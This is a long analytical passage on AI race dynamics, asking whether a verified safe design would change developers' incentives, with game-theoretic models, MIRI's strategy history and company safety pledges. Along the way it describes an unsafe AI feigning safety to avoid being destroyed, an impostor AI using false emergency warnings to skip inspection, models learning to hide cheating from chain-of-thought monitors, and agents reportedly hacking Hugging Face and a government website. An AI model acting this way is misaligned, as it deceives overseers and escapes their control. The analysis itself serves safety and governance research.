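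How much this matters depends on whether rivals would race anyway. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. If a race is already that intense, another reason to hurry may not speed it up much. The added distrust would still do harm, because governments that expect sabotage from each other's laboratories will find it harder to agree on anything else.

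Wei Dai asks what a "sane and moral process" for approving such a plan would be, and whether anyone has written one down. He thinks a small team working fast and in secret could hardly have one. He also mentions people's tendency to see themselves as careful and others as reckless. This bias would lead every leading laboratory to conclude that it was the responsible one and had to win.

One commenter replied that, given the stakes, the plan should go ahead if someone really had a solution, had checked it repeatedly and had arranged decent governance. Another, partly playing devil's advocate, argued that the alternatives have the same faults. An international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would also have to make up its own ethics, and some of its staff would be within reach of world-altering power.

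These replies are stronger for a proven design than for MIRI's actual position, since MIRI had no solution to check. But Dai has doubts about proofs too. In cryptography, researchers have reviewed published security proofs and discovered only years later that some rested on wrong assumptions, for instance about what an attacker could do. A small secret team's proof would get far less review.

Publishing the design would let outsiders review it properly, but it would also help rivals catch up. If the developer kept the design secret to protect its lead, outsiders would have to take its word that the system was safe. Publishing the safety part and keeping the rest secret might be the best compromise. Even then, nobody outside could check what the developer intended to do once it had won the race.

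*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a major danger in itself. Its recommendations include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. These are sensible precautions against a tyrant, but they would also make it harder for a benevolent enforcer to get far enough ahead.

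### The impostor problem

Commenters under *Imposing FAI* argued that a Friendly AI would contain the unfriendly ones. Someone pointed out that an unfriendly AI would exploit this theory by convincing people first that it was Friendly, and then that another unfriendly AI was "almost ready" somewhere. It might not need to pass as Friendly if it could argue that it was the less dangerous of the two.

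Good behaviour would not prove that the system is safe, because an unsafe AI can look safe until it is powerful, as Yudkowsky argued against Hibbard's draft. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that an unsafe AI would have a motive to pretend to be safe, since it could not pursue its goals if people destroyed it first. The economist Bryan Caplan, who rejects other parts of Yudkowsky's case, agreed with a similar claim on Econlib (2016).

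A verified safe design would help most by letting inspectors compare a system with the design instead of judging it by its conduct. They would also need to confirm that the system they inspected was the one running. An unsafe system presented as safe would have trouble passing both checks.

A supposed emergency would make it hard to insist on the check. Suppose the check takes three months and a system warns that a hostile rival will be ready in three weeks. Waiting could be fatal if the warning is true, but an impostor would give the same warning to avoid the check. To tell whether it was true, people would need their own inspectors or spies to find out what was happening inside the rival's laboratory. The safest policy would be to decide in advance which systems qualify and never to give a system power on the strength of its own warnings. The same policy would be wise for companies that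 say they must win because their competitors are careless.

### Policing by many safe systems

If no single system can get far enough ahead, perhaps many safe ones could act as the enforcer together. Vladimir Nesov's reply under *Imposing FAI* makes a case for Friendly AI that doesn't require enforcement. Even if there is no intelligence explosion and AGIs have no great advantage over people, he argues, a Friendly AI would be worth having as long as it could compete, because its goals would stay fixed while human values drifted. If it survived, some real portion of the world's resources would go to things people value. Nesov expected a strong first-mover advantage, but his argument doesn't depend on one.

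Another commenter objected that this didn't answer the post, because someone with a theory of Friendliness but no AGI would still have to persuade whoever builds AGI first to accept the alignment tax. The objection is fair. Nesov's reply also works only if that tax is low enough for the Friendly AI to compete and if no single rival can destroy the world. The second condition is the one Yudkowsky sets for a majoritarian strategy.

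Turchin and Denkenberger go further and describe a net of AIs that acts as a police force. Together the AIs would be far more intelligent than any rogue, and they would be transparent so that they could watch one another. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the human body, in which some 30 trillion cells defend against the unlimited growth of any single cell. The AIs would also have different goals, so a mistake in one set of goals would not be fatal. For this to work, the AIs would have to benefit from cooperating and have a peaceful way to settle disputes. They call the result a "multipolar singleton" because constant negotiation would replace a single ruler.

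The comparison with the body is less reassuring than it sounds, because cancer is one of the most common causes of death. The body's cells also share almost all their genes, which gives them a better reason to cooperate than the AIs would have.

A single published design would also reduce the variety the scheme relies on. If every police AI followed the same design, an error like Hibbard's in the specification would affect all of them. But systems with a common, provable design could trust each other much more easily. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

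*Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* argues that defensive AIs of this kind would work only if people know how to align them reliably and the defenders keep a strong strategic advantage over every unaligned AI. A verified design would meet only the first condition. Whether defenders could stay ahead depends on their alignment tax and on whether attack is easier than defence, as it may be if infecting people is easier than curing them. The explainer adds that a coordinated group of defenders, which the researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan", might end up with uncontested power. If its members always agreed, the group would not be so different from a single enforcer, though at least more people might have had a say in choosing them.

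### How long a lead would have to last

A single enforcer can succeed only if its lead is longer than the time it needs to gain the power to stop others and then use it. Write *L* for the lead, *g* for the time needed to gain that power and *u* for the time needed to use it. The safe developer also loses some time, *a*, to the alignment tax. The condition is:

*L* − *a* > *g* + *u*

In their earlier paper, Turchin and Denkenberger thought Google might be one or two years ahead of its competitors. Recent leads have been much shorter. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the frontier lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail by about four months. If so, after about four months the enforcer would have to deal with anyone who could afford enough chips,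 as well as a few large companies.

A seven-week lead is plenty if Yudkowsky's guess of one week is right, but far too short for a plan that begins by forming a world government. So the data on leads can't settle the argument without an estimate of how fast a leading system could turn its lead into power.

Suppose the leader needs another year's progress at developers' current pace, and then four weeks to act. If AI speeds up the leader's research, the leader needs less time. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the alignment tax.

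| Speed of the leader's progress | Weeks to gain and use the power | Shorter than 7 weeks? | Shorter than 4 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 56 | No | No |
| 2 times | 30 | No | No |
| 5 times | 14 | No | Yes |
| 10 times | 9 | No | Yes |
| 25 times | 6 | Barely | Yes |

Faster research doesn't automatically lengthen the lead in weeks. A rival seven weeks behind on the same path gets the same acceleration seven weeks later, but in the meantime the gap in ability grows, which is what the enforcer needs. The lead would grow only if rivals couldn't follow, perhaps because the leader kept its methods secret or bought up the chips. A comment under *What I Think, If Not Why* describes keeping a project secure for two years as difficult but hardly unheard of. With a two-year lead, the leader in the table could succeed even at today's speed.

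*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that we should expect a century of technological progress in under a decade once AI research effort rivals the human total. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the effort AIs can supply grows about 25-fold, because running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper each year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times. Progress could accelerate even more in fields like computer science, where researchers don't have to wait for slow physical experiments. Acting against rivals in the physical world might not speed up nearly as much.

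Evidence from inside a laboratory is more modest so far. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they should be read with some caution. It also reported that September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Doubling the speed would require instantly automating half the work, and a 25-fold gain would require automating 96%. This arithmetic is crude, since AIs can also do extra work that nobody would have paid people to do, but it suggests that most of the acceleration would come late, when little human work remained. AI's share of the work went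 from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so it could reach that point fairly soon.

Some people doubt that self-improvement would turn into a takeoff. Another commenter under *What I Think, If Not Why* pointed out that an AI able to improve itself need not set off a cascade of further improvements. But *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists.

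At today's pace, nobody could count on a long enough lead. Leads measured on released models may understate a company's private lead, but the private lead would have to be several times longer to change this conclusion. A hard takeoff could make the typical seven-week lead sufficient, but the winner would then depend largely on who happened to be ahead in those weeks. If applying the safe design took eight weeks, a developer with a typical lead would lose it before switching the system on.

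### Why MIRI gave up on building it first

MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with this plan, no longer pursues it. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation began working on how to make AI Friendly. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, it planned in the 2000s to create the first Friendly AI itself, and later aimed to support safety research for others to use.

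MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the effort had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, aiming to get the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Gretta Duleba put the goal more bluntly in the section titled "Shut it Down" in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*.

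Bourgon explains that MIRI used to place much more hope in a technical answer to the spread of AGI, because the difficulties of such an agreement seemed so obvious. Then MIRI became less hopeful of finding that answer in time, while politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. MIRI gave the same two reasons for the change in its April 2024 newsletter. Bourgon still considered policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to do so. MIRI has since drafted an agreement of its own.

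MIRI's retreat is weaker evidence against the enforcer plan than it may seem. MIRI changed course largely because it doubted that anyone could make a powerful AI safe in time, and a verified safe design would remove that doubt. Wei Dai's criticism would still apply, because he thinks the plan was bad even given what people knew before they learned how hard alignment was. A proof would not answer his questions about who approves the system, who checks the team and why anyone else should trust it.

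The halt that Bourgon describes would end only when people understand these systems far better than they do now and can keep them out of the hands of "malicious or incautious actors". A proof of safety might do much to meet the first condition, but not the second.

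## What a safe design changes in a race between developers

If no developer is far enough ahead to stop the others, each has to decide how much speed to give up for safety while its rivals decide the same thing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which later models of AI races still cite, turns this decision into a mathematical game. The game doesn't include a published safe design, but adding one takes a single extra symbol and gives a rough idea of how little the design would have to slow developers down for them to use it.

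### The race without the design

In the game, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

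The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to only a tenth of the gap in ability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 0.1, such a team always beats a fully safe one, whatever their abilities.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

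Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a developer can know its budget and its staff without knowing how hard AGI is. Every team is then in the same position, so all of them choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ.
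- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. It loses ε/*n*.

No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Setting *se*/µ equal to 1/*n* gives

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Teams stop short of dropping all their precautions because a race that will probably end in disaster isn't worth much to the winner.

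With five teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams it is 50%.

If all five teams chose full safety, each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.04 to 0.2. But if they agreed to this and one team secretly lowered its safety to 0.6, its chance of winning would rise from 20% to about 60% and its expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.36, while everyone would face a 24% chance of disaster.

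Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The chance of disaster is

- 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if µ is less than *en* − *e* + 1;
- (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/[(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to *s* − Δ. It has no reason to do so if the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. The chance of disaster is then

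- 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if µ is less than *e*;
- 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] otherwise.

In the five-team example, the risk rises slightly, from 80% to 83%, whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's. Ignorance is always safest in this game, but which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on µ and *e*. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public information can raise or lower the risk. States may discover that they are far apart and race less hard, or that they are close and drop their precautions.

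### Lowering the price of safety

In the original game, a unit of safety always costs one point of score. Let λ be that price instead, so that a team's score is *c* − λ*s*. This extension is not in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues. λ plays the part of the alignment tax, and it is the same for every team because the design is public. Cutting safety by ε now raises the chance of winning by λε/µ, and the same balance of gain and loss gives

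*s* = µ/(λ*en*).

Teams choose full safety only if λ is at most µ/(*en*). In the five-team example that is 0.2, so the design has to remove 80% of the alignment tax. With two teams it would have to remove half, and with ten teams 90%. Less enmity also reduces the required cut, to 60% for five teams with *e* = 0.5.

Lowering λ has the same effect as raising µ, so the formulas for better-informed teams still work with µ/λ in place of µ. For five teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

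| λ | Tax removed | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0% | less than 0.1% | 12% |

The 80% figure is therefore a best case. If the teams can see each other's progress, even a safe design that puts a team at very little disadvantage leaves some risk, because the best two teams will sometimes be nearly tied and the small advantage from skimping on safety could decide the race. None of these percentages is a forecast, since nobody has measured µ, *e* or λ for real developers.

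A proof alone doesn't change λ, because it doesn't make the design quicker to build. In the original game, λ was 1 and full safety was always available, but each of the five teams chose only a fifth of it. If the proof covers only simple systems, or every new component needs its own proof, building to the design could slow a team down more than ordinary precautions would.

Publishing the design might reduce λ a lot if most of the burden was discovering it, but not if the burden comes from slower training, extra checking or the loss of abilities that the specification rules out.

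A proof that precautions work would not lead teams that had doubted them to take more. Suppose they had believed that a unit of precaution gave only half a unit of safety, and the proof shows that it gives a whole one. They would still choose the same *s*, because their doubts had halved both the harm they expected from cutting corners and the value they placed on winning, and the two effects cancel. The AI would still be safer than they had expected.

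### Spending safety gains on speed

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how this could happen in a race between two states. Each state can wait, deploy a fairly well-understood version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of finishing first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two of them alike.

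In one of their examples, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If each deployment of the powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. If the chance is above about 20%, both can hold off at first, then use the safer version if the laggard catches up. So researchers who reduced the chance per deployment from 21% to 16% could make a disaster more likely overall.

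Such a reversal is also possible in Armstrong and colleagues' game. Suppose a published technique gives every team a free safety margin *k*, so that its AI works with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)*s*. A team's own precautions now guard against only the remaining danger but slow the team down as much as before, so it takes fewer of them. In the five-team example, a free margin of 10% lowers the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 18%. At a margin of about 17%, the teams drop their own precautions entirely. The chance of a good outcome rises above the original 20% only when the free margin exceeds 20%.

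This warning applies more to partial safety results than to a complete design. Stafford and colleagues find that, beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk. They also find that improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. A proof that covered the most powerful systems would probably take developers past that level of safety. But the work leading up to it might not, and Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until those results can reduce the risk substantially.

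A design that everyone copies could also affect when firms deploy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms may deploy too early to get ahead, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Firms may also deploy too late, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments. If the shared design is safe, early deployment matters much less.

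### What a sanction has to take away

Developers may tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most rather than calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory. In the model, a developer that ignores safety moves *v* times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *p* of losing its earnings to a setback.

In a short race, where the final prize is far larger than any income along the way, two careful developers split the prize. A reckless developer wins the whole prize against a careful one and splits it with another reckless one.

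- Everyone does better if all are careful, as long as *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.
- Careful behaviour spreads only if it earns more against an even mix of careful and reckless rivals, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). The 3 appears because a reckless developer wins three times as much from such a mix, before allowing for speed and setbacks.

If recklessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off being careful but tend to become reckless, so Han and colleagues think regulation helps here. Below 33%, they think it does harm by delaying the benefits of AI. But they count only the developers' own gains and losses, and a disaster that killed people outside the race could justify regulation at a much lower risk.

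If a published design removed 98% of the speed advantage in this model, *v* would fall from 1.5 to 1.01, but the upper threshold would drop only from 78% to 67%, because a developer who is 1% faster still wins the whole prize. In the game of Armstrong and colleagues, luck often outweighs a small advantage, so a design that nearly removes the advantage does much more good. How much of the advantage a design must remove therefore depends on how reliably a slightly better system wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

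Han and colleagues also include a chance that a reckless developer gets caught and loses that round's income. In a short race this chance affects neither threshold, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize. A regulator would have to take away much more to have an effect.

The five-team game gives some idea of how much. Suppose a regulator fines each team in proportion to the safety it gives up, whether or not it wins, with a fine of *f* for a team that takes no precautions. Equilibrium safety becomes (µ/λ*e*)(1/*n* + *f*), up to the maximum of 1. Without a design that lowers the tax, full safety requires *f* = 0.8, which is 80% of what a successful AI is worth to the team that builds it. If the design halves the tax, *f* = 0.3 is enough. Because a disaster might leave nobody to pay the fine, the regulator also has to collect it before the race ends.

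This is a good argument for combining a design with a law, because each makes the other's task easier. Rewards can also help. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts suggest that teams could share knowledge only with others that follow the safety rules. They also cite research on cooperation in which the most efficient policy is to reward compliance until enough people comply, then punish the rest. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that a leader could share its discoveries with a laggard in exchange for restraint.

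Researchers have begun to test similar races on people. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development earns more in every round, whatever the other player does, but each unsafe choice adds to the player's risk of losing everything at the end. The risk level is the chance that a player who always chooses unsafe development loses everything. If players must choose one strategy and keep to it, safe play by both is stable only above a risk level of 51.5%, and unsafe play by both is stable up to 92.1%, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Between those levels, both outcomes are stable, and each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

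The experiment found that people who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Stafford and colleagues predict similar behavior from a laggard with a decent chance of winning by cutting corners, at least when enmity is high. So developers trailing the leader may be the most tempted to skip a safe design, and even a modest tax could deter them from using one.

### When developers can watch and respond

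In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, but real developers can change their minds when they see what others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate *g*, while the firms can advance at any speed up to 1. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

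Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens the firms while they race:

- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms cannot sustain a safe pace;
- between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and keeping a safe pace are equilibria;
- above (1 − *g*)α, firms can still sustain a safe pace, but racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium.

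With α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1 if safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine tenths of that speed, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. But it doesn't guarantee restraint, because if the hazard grows in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as the firms.

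A published design would be a sudden jump in safety knowledge. Both firms could then race without danger until their systems became more capable than the proof covered, when they would face the same choice again. They would avoid this only if the design stayed valid at every level of capability.

In the middle range, a firm keeps to the safe pace because its rival would otherwise start racing and never stop. That threat works only if the rival discovers the cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms keep new models private for a while, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds, and in part of the middle range a long enough delay makes restraint impossible. This complicates the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safest, because secrecy undermines an agreement that firms have to keep over time, even if it may make a race safer when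 each firm chooses only once.

One firm usually can't solve the problem by slowing down first. In an example from the middle range, a leader that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep both firms racing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that if there are enough firms, they race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out would still suffer in the disaster, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation in a two-player race the "suicide region". In both models, a developer can fully accept its critics' warnings about the danger and still race.

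If firms race for these reasons, requiring more safety work may not be enough. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories during the period when AI begins to automate AI research. In his starting scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If all three laboratories had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. A common limit on the share they use for capability research would reduce it to 4.1% but lengthen the race to 69 months.

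These figures depend heavily on the scenario Gan chose. But the gap exists because safety spending does not reduce what each laboratory stands to gain by finishing first, and that applies more widely.

Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the common pace on their own if each published its capability discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Publishing a safe design, by contrast, gives rivals a way to be careful but leaves them free to compete on everything else.

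### Developers who don't weigh the risks this way

The developers in all these models know how dangerous their choices are, whereas real developers disagree about the danger. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts note that people who think the risk is low will skip precautions more often. Developers can also misjudge their rivals, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* warns that a developer that overestimates a competitor may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

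A safe design that puts its users at only a small disadvantage in the race does little about a developer who sees no danger at all. In the five-team example, all the teams should choose full safety when that disadvantage, λ, is 0.2. If four do, and the fifth takes no precautions because it dismisses the danger, the fifth wins 40% of the time. Even if the design carried no disadvantage, a team that didn't use it would win one race in five, and every such win would be a disaster.

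Some developers care about safety for its own sake. Enmity captures part of this, since a team with *e* = 0 only wants the AI to go well and always chooses full safety. But if only one of the five teams insists on full safety, while the other four have *e* = 1 and λ is at its original value of 1, that team wins about one race in 5,000. The others effectively have one fewer competitor, so they raise their safety from 0.2 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%.

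Whether a principled developer can do better than that depends on how its rivals respond. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, reports that a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution. But in Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

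## Voluntary adoption by AI companies

Some developers would use a safe design even if no law or stronger rival forced them to. Nobody has published a proven safe design for AGI, so there is no way to count how many would. The best available evidence is what happened to the many less ambitious safety methods that researchers have published and the many safety promises that AI companies have made.

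### Three published methods

Training on human feedback is the main example of successful voluntary adoption. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly as a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of the original, which had 175 billion parameters. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, though the people who rated the answers were an additional cost.

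OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about a year Anthropic, Google and Meta had released chatbots trained on human feedback. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described this kind of training as a "traditional" method in its safety report on GPT-4.5.

Nobody had to enforce adoption, because a company that skipped the method ended up with a worse product. In the terms of the race model, safety helped a company compete. This is close to the hopeful case in *Imposing FAI*, where Friendliness makes an AI stronger and everyone can see it. But the companies wanted better products, and the safety that came with them was limited. A model that learns to win people's approval can also learn to flatter them. So the episode mainly confirms what few people doubted, that developers will copy a safety method that is good for business.

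Keeping a model's reasoning readable is a harder test of voluntary adoption. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read it and may spot a plan to cheat. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader also reads the reasoning and marks down anything sinister, the model may learn to leave that out and go on cheating. A developer who wants honest reasoning therefore has to resist punishing what it finds there.

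In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect the readability of a model's chain of thought. The paper's 41 authors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, which is unusual agreement among competitors. But none listed xAI or a Chinese developer as an employer, and researchers who sign a recommendation don't commit their companies to it.

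According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), readable reasoning could disappear if developers change the rewards they use in training or switch to "latent" reasoning, in which a model works in internal numbers instead of words. A company might do either for ordinary commercial reasons. Keeping the reasoning readable also adds an expense, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls a "monitorability tax". A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. This expense recurs every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training on human feedback once per model.

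Developers may not have to give up much so far to keep their models' reasoning readable, since OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at its current scale did not seem to harm readability much. That could change if latent reasoning, which is not written out as text, turned out to be much more efficient.

OpenAI says it follows the practice. Its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* explains that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that its monitors keep working. It also admits that OpenAI accidentally broke this rule by letting some graders see the reasoning of models it later released. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence of damage. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety group Redwood Research, mostly agreed. In this small example, a developer adopted a method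 and implemented it wrongly, but then found and disclosed the error.

Other companies' practices are harder to establish. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, ran a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Their willingness to let outsiders read this reasoning doesn't show that they kept it out of training. OpenAI has published its tests so that other developers can report the same measurements. Customers can't tell whether a company grades its models' reasoning, so a company that quietly started doing this would probably lose no business.

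Anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards trained into it. OpenAI acknowledged when it released its own open-weight models that the developer can't then revoke access. If a developer published a system built to a verified safe design, it would have the same weakness, because the proof wouldn't cover an altered copy.

### Promises to pause

Companies have also promised to limit their own AI development. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May.

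A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. The group included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, so the idea had reached China within eight months.

The policies that companies adopted were alike mostly in form. Each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them. Any voluntary standard for a proven design would have the same loophole, since a developer could comply by proving something undemanding. Several of the sixteen companies missed the deadline for publishing a policy and faced few consequences.

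People in the industry were open to restraint. In the spring of 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 safety practices for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Each practice except one had majority support, and 98% of respondents favoured third-party audits of models. Employees of the AGI laboratories were more supportive than academics, with average agreement of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers chose whom to invite, and just over half answered, so the sample probably leans towards people who care about safety.

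The least popular practices are more revealing than the popular ones:

| Practice | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Allow third-party model audits | 1.8 |
| Let other laboratories scrutinise the work | 0.7 |
| Avoid jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Notify other laboratories | 0.4 |

An audit takes time and causes a company some embarrassment, but the practices at the bottom could make it lose its position in the race, either by giving information to competitors or by limiting how far ahead it can get.

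Anthropic invented the promise to pause, but version 3.0 of its policy dropped that commitment in February 2026. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer pause when safeguards were missing. A decent argument for this change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one get ahead.

But the new condition removes most of the promise's value. The typical lead is about seven weeks, so Anthropic could seldom count on having a significant one. The promise now no longer applies in a close race, when people would most want Anthropic to keep it.

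### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to download. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, a wave of admissions about similar misbehaviour followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training.

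Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had only six days at OpenAI to examine what had gone wrong, two at first and the rest over two return visits. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three later complained that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident.

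On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced models in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Researchers had recently left Anthropic and warned that AI could threaten human existence, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the promise the same day and said that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access".

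This kind of access would be very useful for a published safe design, because an evaluator inside the company could confirm that the system actually running followed it. Evaluators have mostly tested models from the outside, shortly before release. But GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after the essay, points out that the risks also depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally.

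GovAI wanted the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter and a clear procedure for raising the alarm. It thought the assessments should cover at least how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

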